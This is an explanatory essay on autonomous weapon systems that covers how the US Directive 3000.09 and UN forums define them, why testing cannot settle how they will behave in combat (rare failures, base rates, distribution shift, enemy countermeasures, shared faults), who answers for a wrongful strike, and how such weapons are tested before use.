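# Testing how autonomous weapons behave in real conditions, and who answers for them

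## What is an autonomous weapon, and what would it mean to validate one?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that can select and attack targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Some are guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship. Others are missiles or small aircraft that fly to an area, search it and strike whatever matches a stored description of a target. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that the person who launches such a weapon may not know precisely which target it will hit, or when and where, and that not every such weapon uses artificial intelligence.

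A soldier with a rifle can hold fire on seeing that the target is a farmer. Someone who launches an autonomous weapon has to rely on a judgement that engineers, testers and commanders made earlier about how it will behave in places they may never have seen. Most of the evidence for that judgement comes from testing. If the judgement is wrong and the weapon kills the wrong people, the cause has to be found, and someone may be held responsible.

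### The American definitions

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, provides an influential set of definitions. The department issued the Directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that it classifies weapons by what the human operator does and hardly at all by how sophisticated the machine is.

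The Directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets ...". Engaging a target means attacking it. The 2012 text used the phrase "human operator". The revision dropped "human" but defined an operator as a person. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted this change and concluded that the definition of an autonomous weapon system had not changed in substance.

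A human-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operator can watch its engagements and halt them before the damage becomes unacceptable. It is still autonomous because it can fire without anyone's consent. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. It may still do much by itself, such as tracking the target, timing the shot and steering the last stretch of flight. Military writers often say that a semi-autonomous weapon has a human "in the loop", a supervised one a human "on the loop", and an unsupervised autonomous one a human "out of the loop".

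Under the Directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks is a "specific target group", but a model of tank is not. An operator who sends a weapon after the six tanks on a certain road has therefore selected the targets, whereas one who sends it after any tank of a given model in the valley has left the selection to the weapon.

In a hypothetical case, an army unit launches a loitering munition, a flying weapon that circles over an area, searches for a target and destroys itself in striking it. The operator has set it to search a given area for mobile radar vehicles for up to 30 minutes. The munition carries a camera and an image classifier, a program trained on labelled pictures to sort new ones. It flies out of radio contact and, partway through the search, dives on a civilian truck.

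This munition is an autonomous weapon because "mobile radar vehicles" describes a type of target, not a specific group. The operator chose a place, a time and that type of target, but did not choose the truck. The munition is not human-supervised, because without a radio link nobody can watch it or call it off.

The invented case favours the weapon in one respect, because its intended target is military by nature, but the truck is still destroyed. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) separates objects that are military by nature, such as radars, tanks and warships, from objects that become lawful targets only through how they are used, such as a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying passengers. The committee sees significantly less risk of hitting something protected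 when a weapon hunts for radars than when it hunts for buses of that sort.

### Forty years of practice

Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the Directive, says in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s. His main example is the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun on warships. When more missiles approach than the crew can handle, an operator switches on an algorithm, and the gun aims and fires by itself.

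Radar-seeking missiles are nearly as familiar. A pilot who believes an enemy radar is ahead launches the missile, which flies some distance, turns on its seeker, detects a radar and homes in on it. Nobody supervises it after launch. Horowitz remarked that the radar might be on top of a school or a hospital.

Specialists disagree about how to classify such a missile. Horowitz calls it semi-autonomous. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, count it as autonomous, along with missile interceptors and even landmines (the Directive excludes mines). The text of the Directive supports Horowitz, but it makes the classification depend on how the missile is used as well as on its hardware. A "fire and forget" missile is semi-autonomous if its users rely on tactics that make it as likely as possible that the seeker, once switched on, will find only the targets an operator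 has selected. That label becomes hard to defend if they launch the same missile towards a coast where any of a dozen radars might be transmitting.

The invented munition has a real predecessor, Israel's Harpy, a radar-seeking loitering munition that entered service in the late 1980s. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes weapons of that generation as predictable because their tracking functions were simple.

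### Definitions in dispute

No binding international definition of an autonomous weapon exists. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that international forums used no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems. On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted a characterisation by consensus, as its chair reported in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting. The wording, as quoted by Lundgren and Wood, covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life" without intervention by an operator. This is a working description in one forum, whose members agreed in November to spend two more years on an instrument, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous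 weapons regulation* (2026).

The group had difficulty with the word "lethal" while drafting the description. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, records successive attempts at the September 2025 session to make clear that a weapon is not excluded merely because it can also be used without killing anyone. Lundgren and Wood find the adopted wording far too broad, because it would cover an interceptor built only to hit missiles, since the debris can kill people if it lands on a town.

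The *Rolling Text* (2025) of the CCW GGE on LAWS specified that a system still fits the description even if a human operator sets its target parameters. Under that wording, the hypothetical munition would not fall outside the category just because a person had told it to look for radar vehicles.

Some definitions require much more. In 2017 the British defence ministry reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and stated in the same document that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing any. Lundgren and Wood think this definition, which the ministry has since softened, looks tailored to that statement. They also object to a definition by the philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard, under which an autonomous weapon can change its own internal states and may be able to change the rules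 by which it does so. Lundgren and Wood argue that nobody could test a weapon that rewrites its rules in the field, so no state could lawfully use one, and the definition therefore decides the debate over a ban before it has started. Their objection is stronger against definitions that require this ability than against Taddeo and Blanchard's, which only allows for it.

The broad American definition is more useful for questions of testing, because doubt about how a weapon will behave begins once nobody approves each target, whether the mechanism that selects it is simple or sophisticated.

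### What learned recognition changes

How a weapon recognizes targets affects how much doubt there is about its behavior. Engineers design a radar seeker to respond to a signal whose features they can write down, and a tester can vary those features one at a time. An image classifier learns its criterion from training pictures, so no engineer has written down what counts as a match. Horowitz described to Schneider a loitering munition that checks one image after another for, say, a Russian tank, and strikes when it classifies an image as a match.

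Simmons-Edler and colleagues identify several consequences. Learned models are brittle, so their performance can fall quickly in conditions that their training data did not cover, even if the difference would seem irrelevant to a person. They are also opaque, so an auditor may be unable to establish why a model produced a particular output. And their performance can drift after deployment. In one hypothetical example from the paper, a weapon's model is trained on many kinds of landscape, but its makers validate it only in temperate Europe. Repeated tuning to the European trials could make it perform worse in the tropics, even though its training included the tropics.

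In the invented case, a Harpy-type seeker would not target a truck that transmits nothing. A camera would not protect the truck in this way, but it can find a radar vehicle whose crew has switched off the transmitter, which is a good military reason for wanting a camera.

### Software that only recommends

Decision-support programs also use learned recognition, but they do not carry out attacks. They sift intelligence and propose targets to military staff, who decide whether to order a strike. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list Israel's Lavender and the American Project Maven as examples. The Directive does not cover these programs because they are not weapons. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would still put them under the same oversight as weapons that use machine learning, because their advice can influence a decision to kill.

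That is a fair argument about oversight, but the evaluator has to test different things in the two cases. With advisory software, an error kills someone only if a person fails to catch it, so an evaluator needs to study the program and its users together. In the invented case, the classifier's error triggers the fuse without a person checking it first.

### Verification, validation and the standard to meet

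Engineers use "verification" for checking that a system meets its specification, and "validation" for checking that it does what its users need in the conditions where they will use it. Suppose the specification for the munition requires its classifier to recognise 95 of every 100 radar vehicles in a fixed library of photographs. A munition that recognises 96 passes verification. But if the library contains no civilian trucks of similar size and outline, the result shows almost nothing about whether the munition will avoid attacking such trucks, which validation would have to test.

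Testing has two broad stages. Developmental testing is done during design to find and fix faults. In operational testing, typical users try the weapon in realistic conditions so that officials can decide whether it is fit for use. The Directive requires both stages, as well as verification and validation, for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

It also requires these measures to give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will function as anticipated in realistic operational environments, against adaptive adversaries who take "realistic and practicable countermeasures". The weapon must complete its engagements within a timeframe, an area and other limits that fit the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must break off the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. It must also be robust enough to limit the probability and consequences of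 failure.

The Directive's glossary defines "failure" broadly enough to include jamming, decoys, other enemy actions and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield", as well as coding errors and malfunctions. A manufacturer therefore cannot dismiss a wrong strike by saying that the enemy tricked the sensor.

The glossary also relaxes the demand in another way. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and explicitly excludes achieving the lowest possible risk by never firing. The Department of Defense puts no figure on "acceptable" or "sufficient", but makes its under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Testers therefore know what kind of thing they have to show, but must look elsewhere to find out how sure they have to be.

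In the truck example, the munition struck inside its area and within its 30 minutes, as the standard requires. It was out of radio contact and could not get input from an operator, so it could only break off the attack. It would do that only if some measurement registered as out of bounds, and a classifier that gives a truck a high score as a radar vehicle produces no such warning. Limits on time and area confine the harm but do not ensure that the target is the right one.

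The strike is an unintended engagement, which the Directive defines as force against people or objects that the commander or operator did not mean to attack. The testers' calculations may still have been correct. If a standard allows some level of such strikes, a weapon that properly passed will eventually carry one out.

### What it means to answer for a strike

People use the word "accountability" for several things, and in a case like this one, some can apply without the others. In the narrow sense, it means someone has to explain what happened and face consequences, such as losing a command. Moral responsibility concerns blame, and depends on what a person knew, could have foreseen and could have done differently. Criminal guilt requires a court to find that a particular person committed a particular offence, usually with intent or something close to it. Liability is a duty to pay compensation,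 which a state or company can sometimes owe even if no individual committed a crime.

So the commander who ordered the launch might have to explain it to an inquiry, and lose their post, without having committed a crime. A government might pay the driver's family even if no officer is disciplined or convicted. An engineer who hid a bad test result might deserve the most blame and never be taken to court.

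There is broad agreement that the machine itself cannot answer for the use of force. Horowitz told Schneider that American policy and law require human responsibility for it, whether the weapon is autonomous or a bow and arrow. *Statement on Box V* (2026), from the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, welcomes a line in the United Nations draft saying that responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines. It adds that neither means much without meaningful human control, the coalition's standard for how far people must be able to direct a weapon. Neither position settles which person answers, or in which of these senses.

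Much of the debate concerns the "responsibility gap", in which a machine does wrongful harm and no person meets the conditions for responsibility. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) has warned that this focus is incomplete because autonomous weapons may also fail in ways that nobody foresaw, and ordinary methods of assigning responsibility do little to manage such failures. Both problems arise at launch. Sari (2026) argues that the legal duty to verify a target applies to the actual person or object the weapon ends up attacking, so nobody can fully meet it when activating the weapon. The operator of the invented munition could check the map, the time limit and the description of a radar vehicle, but there was not yet a truck to check.

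## Why can tests not settle how the weapon will behave in combat?

A test records what a weapon did on particular days in particular places. Anyone who uses the results to predict what the weapon will do in a war has to argue that the war will be enough like the test, and that argument can fail for several unrelated reasons. More testing removes some of them, but others would remain even if the testers had unlimited money.

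### More combinations than anyone can try

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists conditions that can affect an autonomous system. They include temperature, cloud, wind, visibility and the angle of the sun, as well as vegetation, buildings, snow, pedestrians, wildlife, other vehicles and the enemy's actions. The guidebook estimates that there are "billions to trillions" of combinations. Even ten factors with five settings each give almost 10 million, and a test range that flew ten sorties a day would need more than 2,600 years to try each one once.

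Testers of older weapons faced the same multiplication, but they could calculate some results they had not tested. Equations describe how a bomb falls, so a tester who has dropped one from 10,000 and 20,000 feet can work out what it will do from 15,000. Where the equations did not apply, a crew could notice unusual conditions and adjust. An autonomous weapon has no crew, and the guidebook warns that there may be no physical model that predicts a learned component's outputs. Its example is a driverless vehicle whose camera software might stop it at any patch of a certain red, whatever the shape. The software would pass every test that used only ordinary stop signs, so the tester would not find the fault.

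*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre 2016), a study for the think tank Center for a New American Security, describes an experiment with image classifiers that were generally as good as people at naming objects. When shown patterns that looked to a person like static or wavy lines, the classifiers identified them as animals and other objects with more than 99.6% confidence. These mistakes are so unlike human ones that testers cannot guess which inputs will cause them and test those. Classifiers have improved greatly since that experiment, but the 2025 guidebook still lists manipulated inputs among the risks of learned components.

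Ordinary software can produce surprises too. When eight F-22 fighters first deployed to the Pacific, their onboard computers shut down as they crossed the international date line. Everyone involved knew about the date line, but no test had exposed its effect on the software. Scharre also gives an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous testing has sometimes cut to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even the lowest of those rates would leave about 2,000 errors. NASA eliminated the errors in the space shuttle's code, but that code had only about 500,000 lines, and the method took too much labour to use on anything much larger.

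### Rare failures need many trials

Suppose that, instead of trying to cover every combination, the testers fly the invented munition many times in conditions drawn at random from those it will meet in use. Let p be the chance that it attacks something it should not on any one flight. If the flights are independent, the chance of n flights without such a failure is (1 − p)^n.

The testers want to be able to say that the failure rate is below p with 95% confidence. That means that if the rate were p or worse, a run as clean as theirs would have happened no more than 5% of the time:

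(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides, and reversing the inequality because ln(1 − p) is negative, gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Failure rate the testers want to rule out | Failure-free trials they need | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 100 |

To show with 95% confidence that a weapon's failure rate is below p, testers need about 3 divided by p flights without a failure. For a rate of 1 in 100, they need 299 flights if none fail and 473 if one does. Thirty flights without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 9.5%, or nearly 1 in 10.

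People are bad at judging such rates without data. Scharre recalls that after the space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates within NASA of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimate and managers the lower one. Demonstrating the managers' figure would have taken about 300,000 flights without a loss. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, fewer than 100 missions after Challenger.

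A failure rate that testing has verified as low can also be too high in combat, because a weapon may encounter friendly forces so many times. Scharre gives the example of a weapon with a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking its own side, which officials might reasonably call safe. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, estimated that American Patriot air-defence batteries had millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. At 1 failure in 10,000, that many encounters would produce hundreds of attacks on friendly forces.

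All of these calculations assume that the trials resemble combat. Suppose that 1 wartime flight in 20 passes over burning vehicles, that smoke always makes the munition fail, and that the test range never has a fire. The true failure rate in combat would then be at least 5%, but the testers could fly 30,000 trials without a failure and not discover the problem.

*Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) discusses tests from before 1988 of Aegis, the US Navy's automated combat system for ships, that were more predictable than combat. Threats came only from a predictable area, and crews could tell that a test was about to start when other aircraft left the test area. Repeating such a test 300 times would have given good evidence of how Aegis behaved under those conditions, but much weaker evidence of how it would behave in battle.

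### Targets are rarer in a war than on a range

Even a correct test result can mislead if targets are more common in the test than in use. Suppose the munition's classifier flags 95% of the radar vehicles it photographs and wrongly flags 2% of other vehicles. In a trial with 500 radar vehicles and 500 others, it flags 475 of the radar vehicles and 10 of the others, so about 98% of its flags are correct.

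Now an army unit launches the munition over a valley where only 1 vehicle in 100 is a radar vehicle. Among 10,000 vehicles, 100 are targets and 9,900 are not. The classifier flags 95 of the targets and 198 of the other vehicles, so only 95 of its 293 flags, or about 32%, are right. Since the munition dives on the first vehicle it flags, about two of every three munitions that attack would hit the wrong vehicle.

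The classifier is no worse in the valley than it was on the range. It just has far more chances to make a false match. A commander who asks how accurate the weapon is therefore needs a second number, the share of targets among the vehicles it will pass, and the testers cannot supply it. That number depends on where the unit launches the munition, and it falls as the enemy loses radar vehicles or moves them away. If they have all gone and the munition passes 50 civilian vehicles, the chance that it flags at least one of them is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. (This treats each vehicle as an independent chance of error. If the classifier's mistakes cluster on one model of truck, the risk depends on how many of those trucks are on the road.)

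For 95% of the flags in the valley to be right, the engineers would have to cut the false-flag rate from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 2,000. By the formula for failure-free trials, testers could demonstrate that rate by running the classifier on about 6,000 varied civilian vehicles without one false flag. They can use recorded pictures, which is much more practical than making 6,000 live flights, but the pictures have to resemble what the camera will see in the valley.

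### Places and uses that the tests left out

Engineers call it "distribution shift" when the data a system meets in use differ from the data used to train and test it. The 95% and 2% in the example describe how the munition's classifier performs on a particular set of pictures, so they can change with the pictures, unlike a fixed property such as the munition's weight.

A classifier can pick up any feature of its training pictures that helps it match their labels. If most pictures of radar vehicles come from a base with concrete parking areas, while most pictures of trucks show them on dirt roads, the classifier can learn to treat concrete as a sign of a radar vehicle. Test pictures from the same collection share this pattern, so the test score stays high. The fault appears when the munition flies over a truck parked on concrete and mistakes it for a radar vehicle.

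Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a hypothetical targeting model that was trained on forests and misidentifies vehicles in a desert. They do not measure the loss of accuracy, which would vary between models. But even a moderate loss matters when targets are rare. If the false-flag rate in the valley rose from 2% to 10%, the share of correct flags would fall from about 32% to about 9%.

The Department of Defense guidebook notes that large, representative samples of pictures from the places a weapon might go are hard to obtain, especially for combat against foreign forces. The people who use the weapon may also take it outside the conditions its designers planned for. The guidebook's example is the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed to destroy static targets such as buildings. Aircrews later needed to hit moving vehicles and worked out how to do so with the same bomb. They could judge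 for themselves whether the new technique was working, but if a commander sends an autonomous munition on a new kind of mission, someone has to test whether its software can handle it.

### An enemy looks for the weak points

The trial numbers are based on the assumption that the conditions of use occur at random. That is reasonable for weather, but an enemy will look for the conditions in which the weapon fails and try to reproduce them. Suppose the classifier misses radar vehicles in one paint pattern out of 10,000. Random trials would probably never include that pattern. An enemy who captures a munition, or watches enough attacks, might discover it and paint every radar vehicle that way, which would make a very rare failure routine without any change in the weapon.

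Scharre writes that an enemy can break into the weapon's software, send false data to its sensors (spoofing), or exploit a response that the weapon always makes to a given situation, which he calls behavioural hacking. Testers want a weapon to respond consistently, but a consistent response is easier for an enemy to learn and exploit.

Testers can play the enemy, as the next section describes, but they can try only the tricks they think of, and an opponent can keep devising new ones throughout the war. The Directive's requirement to test against "realistic and practicable countermeasures" therefore depends on how well testers can predict what the enemy will devise.

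### Other machines are part of the conditions

A component that works alone may fail when connected to others. The Department of Defense guidebook calls integration testing necessary but insufficient, since it may not reveal every emergent behaviour (one that appears only when parts or systems operate together). If two units launch munitions into the same valley, smoke from the first strike changes what the second munition's sensors detect. A trial with one munition at a time would not include that effect.

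The enemy's machines are even harder to include in tests, because testers rarely have them. Scharre compares the problem to the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10% in minutes. According to the first official report, an automated program made a sale in 20 minutes that would normally have taken hours, and other firms' high-speed trading programs reacted to it. Later investigators disputed that account, and prosecutors charged a trader in London with manipulating the market. Competing firms do not share their algorithms, so none of them could have tested beforehand how the programs would interact.

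The comparison is imperfect because trading programs react to one another thousands of times faster than most weapons can. It fits best where automated defences and automated attackers respond to each other directly. Regulators gave the stock market "circuit breakers" that halt trading when prices fall too fast, and more than 1,000 of them tripped on one day in August 2015. Scharre points out that no outside authority can halt a battle in that way, so each military would have to build its own limits into its weapons.

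### Changes after the test

Test results apply to the version of the weapon that the testers flew, and may not hold for a later one. If engineers replace a cracked fin, they can often show that the change affects nothing else. But retraining an image classifier may alter millions of numerical settings, and may improve its results on desert pictures while worsening them on snow. To find out, testers would have to repeat the earlier trials, which is called regression testing. This is easy with recorded pictures, but repeating 2,995 live flights after each update would be impractical. A change may also reopen the legal review, which a later section covers.

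Some systems could keep learning in service. The Department of Defense guidebook says such learning is not yet widespread, and warns that test results for these systems are only a "snapshot". In its example, a driverless vehicle gets stuck on fallen branches and then learns to avoid brown surfaces. People might hardly notice the change until the vehicle had to cross brown ground. New learning can also overwrite old learning, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting. A munition that spent months over farmland might lose its ability to handle a rare situation that its original training covered well.

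Ayeza Areej, a researcher at the Centre for Aerospace and Security Studies in Islamabad, argues in Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* that official certification becomes less reliable as a weapon changes. Certification establishes only that the system met certain requirements under certain conditions at one time. She adds that an enemy can use camouflage or electronic warfare to distort what the weapon observes and so influence how it adapts.

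Forbidding all changes would protect the test evidence, but the enemy may already have learned to defeat the frozen software. The guidebook notes that a static system responds predictably to enemy actions, and it also lists failing to use learning where it would have helped as a risk. Updating the software every week keeps the weapon more current but leaves less evidence about each version.

### How far one failure can spread

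If testing cannot rule out failure, it matters how much harm a failure could do. Scharre therefore defines operational risk as the probability of failure together with its consequences. He uses "damage potential" for the harm a weapon could do before a person can correct it. This depends on its warhead and surroundings, how fast it attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel and how long it takes someone to intervene.

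He illustrates this with four radar-hunting weapons that could all use the same seeker and targeting algorithm. In each case he supposes the algorithm mistakes friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

The HARM is an American missile that a pilot launches at a known or likely radar. It flies for about four and a half minutes, so it has little time to find a wrong target. After one bad strike, the pilot can stop launching more. The Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours, which gives it many more chances to find a wrong target. Each Harpy can destroy only one target, but its operators may be unable to recall others already in the air.

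The other two weapons are hypothetical drones that carry several missiles and return to base. The first sends each proposed target to a person for approval, so a person who notices a bad strike can refuse the next. The second attacks without approval, so the same fault could recur until the drone ran out of missiles.

A flaw in one weapon's software is probably present in every weapon of that type, so the same conditions could make many of them fail together. Scharre contrasts this with soldiers, who make many kinds of mistakes, though thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same one.

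Average failure rates hide the danger of faults that every copy of a weapon shares. Suppose each of 1,000 soldiers makes a serious mistake on 1 day in 100, independently of the others. The force makes about 10 mistakes a day and rarely more than 20. Now suppose 1,000 identical weapons share a fault that appears only in a certain kind of haze, which covers the whole front on 1 day in 100. The average is still 10 failures a day, but all 1,000 weapons fail on that one day and none fail on the other 99. Shared faults also weaken calculations based on the number of trials, because flying 300 copies on one clear afternoon does not amount to 300 independent trials.

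Scharre assumes that the weapon works properly and lawfully in most conditions, so his argument applies even to carefully engineered weapons. The problem of shared faults also affects weapons that need human approval and software that only recommends targets. The delay before anyone can intervene is what distinguishes autonomous weapons, and it matters most for those that carry many rounds or that an army launches in large numbers. One of the invented munitions can destroy one truck. If the army launches 200 in one night and learns of the fault in the morning, they could destroy far more.

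### Whether care can prevent accidents

Two schools of research disagree about how far good management can reduce such failures. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory, which holds that accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. The parts of a complex system interact in ways nobody foresees, and when they are also tightly coupled, a fault spreads too quickly for people to step in.

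His textbook case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. As Scharre retells it, moisture from a leaking seal entered an unrelated system and shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. A relief valve then opened as designed but stuck open, and its indicator failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and more than two hours to find the open one. Testing each part separately could have caught these simple faults, but no one had thought to test the combination that caused the accident.

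Scholars of "high-reliability organisations" attribute the low accident rates of some institutions that run dangerous technology to expertise, constant attention to possible failure and learning from near misses. They often cite the US Navy's submarine force, which lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963. After the Thresher sank in 1963, the navy created SUBSAFE, a programme that controls design, materials, construction and testing. An admiral told Congress in 2003 that the navy had lost one submarine since then, and that it was not SUBSAFE-certified.

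Scharre doubts that every military service in many countries could match that discipline for autonomous weapons. An organisation can learn from near misses only if it hears about them, and a munition that flies out of radio contact and destroys itself may leave no evidence of them. Still, the submarine record is hard to reconcile with a strong reading of Perrow, because it shows that complex and hazardous machines can become much safer, even if the risk never reaches zero.

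Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks both schools start too late, because they study what armed forces do with a system after it enters service. He cites a study of military aviation mishaps which found that 70% to 90% of safety-relevant decisions were made in the concept stage. American military software has usually followed a "waterfall" sequence, in which contractors fix the requirements, then design, build and test. Users try the system near the end, when changing the basic design is slow and expensive, so testing may reveal a fault that nobody repairs. For example, exercises had repeatedly shown poor friend-or-foe identification before it contributed to the Patriot shootdowns of 2003.

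His clearest example is an earlier Patriot failure. In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, a battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot's software lost timing precision when it ran for a long time without a restart. Specialists knew this and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to leave the computer running for so long. Perrow's theory fits the case badly because specialists already understood the fault. Better discipline in the battery would not have helped much either, since the people who wrote the software did not know how soldiers used it.

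Ding also discusses the USS Vincennes, a cruiser that used Aegis and shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. The crew had reported that the aircraft was descending when it was climbing. Years earlier, an engineer at the contractor had argued for a display that showed how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, but Aegis entered service without one. Ding contrasts this with the planning software for the 2021 airlift from Kabul. When a surge of flights overloaded it, an Air Force team that worked closely with the users made several repairs within 12 hours.

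Three accidents and one success make his mechanism plausible, but they cannot show how often it causes accidents. Ding says that the accidents had several overlapping causes, that his cases are all American, and that the Kabul software was proven on a single mission. His remedy, frequent changes made with advice from users, should remove faults that a waterfall process would leave in place, but each change also weakens the evidence from earlier trials. That trade-off is probably worthwhile for airlift-planning software, but for a munition's targeting software it depends on how quickly testers can check a new version.

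### Soldiers and ordinary weapons fail too

Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that this standard would rule out every weapon and every army. Nobody has tested an artillery shell in every combination of wind, soil and temperature, or a recruit in every village where he might have to decide whether to fire. Scharre accepts much of this. He acknowledges that people in war kill civilians and their own comrades by mistake, that some commit atrocities on purpose, and that an autonomous weapon might fail less often than one under human control.

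The reply succeeds against any demand for certainty. If a weapon attacks the wrong target half as often as the soldiers who would otherwise do the job, refusing it because it is imperfect would lead to more deaths. It makes sense to compare the weapon with the available alternatives, and limited testing alone is no reason to prefer them.

But the comparison requires the weapon's failure rate in the conditions where the army will use it, which testers have trouble measuring. It also requires the failure rate of soldiers doing the same task with the same share of civilians around them. Even with both rates, testers would know little about the chance that a thousand copies of the weapon will fail on the same day, because the rates are averages. Scharre replies to the defenders that a weapon with a lower failure rate could still carry the greater risk of catastrophe.

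The artillery comparison also falls short because a person chooses the shell's target, whereas the invented munition chooses its own. The shell's designers have to establish where it will land and whether it will explode. Tests of the munition also have to cover how it chooses a target.

Soldiers do make that choice, and their training leaves out many situations. But instructors have long experience of how people apply lessons in new places, and a recruit who can recognise a farm truck in one country will usually recognise one in another. People can also respond to situations nobody prepared them for. Scharre quotes an account of an American air strike in Serbia in April 1999, in which a weapons officer was using a bomb's camera to steer it towards a suspected radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture sharpened and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds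 left, the officer steered the bomb into an empty field.

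## How are autonomous weapons tested before use?

Testers cannot try a weapon in every condition it might meet, so they combine many cheap, approximate tests with a few realistic ones. The Department of Defense's advisory guidebook of September 2025 describes how to do this. A simulator can run a weapon's software through trillions of scenarios, but only because its programmers have simplified the world. A live exercise simplifies much less, but a team can afford only a few. According to the guidebook, no single method produces enough evidence that an autonomous system is safe and effective, and the department does not claim that all of them together would guarantee success.

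It advises starting with bulk tests of a single component. For the invented munition, a team would first run the image classifier alone on thousands of pictures to find conditions in which it neither clearly succeeds nor clearly fails. Test flights are most useful in those conditions, because a trial with a predictable result adds little evidence. If the flights contradict the bulk results, the bulk test probably contained a mistake, so the team corrects the test and reruns it. The team then adds another component, such as the navigation software, and repeats the cycle until it is testing the whole munition.

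### Requirements that testers can check

A requirement that the munition "reliably identify radar vehicles" is untestable because it doesn't specify what result would count as failure. The Department of Defense wants requirements to define which decisions the system has to make, what information it needs to make them, how to judge those decisions, and in what conditions the requirement applies. A testable version might allow the munition to misidentify at most 1 in 2,000 civilian vehicles as radar vehicles, in daylight, over farmland, with visibility of at least 5 kilometres. Testers then know what to count, and commanders know that the requirement doesn't cover dusk or snow.

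The department wants testers to take part at this stage, while conflicting requirements are still easy to fix. If the munition must look at each vehicle from two angles and also strike within ten seconds of seeing a target, engineers may be unable to satisfy both requirements.

Where armed forces already have proficiency standards for people who do a task, testers can apply them to the weapon too. This would make it easier to compare weapons with soldiers, but a suitable standard may not exist, and one written for people may not cover mistakes that people don't make, such as failing to recognise a truck because it is parked on concrete.

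### Tests of the recognition model

Developers divide their labelled pictures into separate sets. They train the classifier on one set, adjust its settings with a "validation" set, and measure its performance on a test set that they have kept apart. (Validation data have little to do with validating the weapon.)

Developers can easily get this separation wrong. If the pictures are video frames and the developers sort them at random, one frame of a truck may land in the training set and the next, almost identical, in the test set. The classifier then scores well by memorizing that truck. The guidebook therefore recommends test data that are independent of the training data and regularly updated as conditions and threats change.

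Testers also have to choose a measure of success. Recall is the share of real targets that the classifier flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are right. A common combined score, F1, is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). The earlier example of the munition's classifier, which flags 95% of radar vehicles and 2% of other vehicles, gives these results:

| Measure | Trial with equal numbers of targets and other vehicles | Valley where 1 vehicle in 100 is a target |
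|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95% | 95% |
| Precision | 98% | 32% |
| F1 | 0.96 | 0.48 |

Recall measures the share of radar vehicles that a weapon detects, so it doesn't show how often the weapon mistakes a truck for one. The F1 score counts both missed radar vehicles and false flags, but gives them equal weight. Since a false flag can kill a driver, testers should also report the rate of false flags separately.

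Testing a classifier on pictures is cheap enough to allow the thousands of trials needed to detect rare errors. But these tests leave out the effects of the rest of the weapon, such as blur from engine vibration or delay from a slow processor. A munition flying at 50 metres per second travels 25 metres during a half-second delay between taking a picture and classifying it.

### Choosing which conditions to try

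American defence regulations require testers to plan their tests with statistical methods. In one such method, the designed experiment, testers change several factors at once according to a plan, so that a few runs provide information about each factor and some combinations of factors.

The earlier example of ten factors with five settings each has millions of combinations, but only 1,125 pairs of settings, such as low sun with snow. (There are 45 ways to choose two factors and 25 ways to set them.) Each run tests 45 pairs, and a standard statistical plan covers every pair exactly twice in 50 runs. If any single setting or pair of settings always makes the munition fail, it will fail during those 50 runs.

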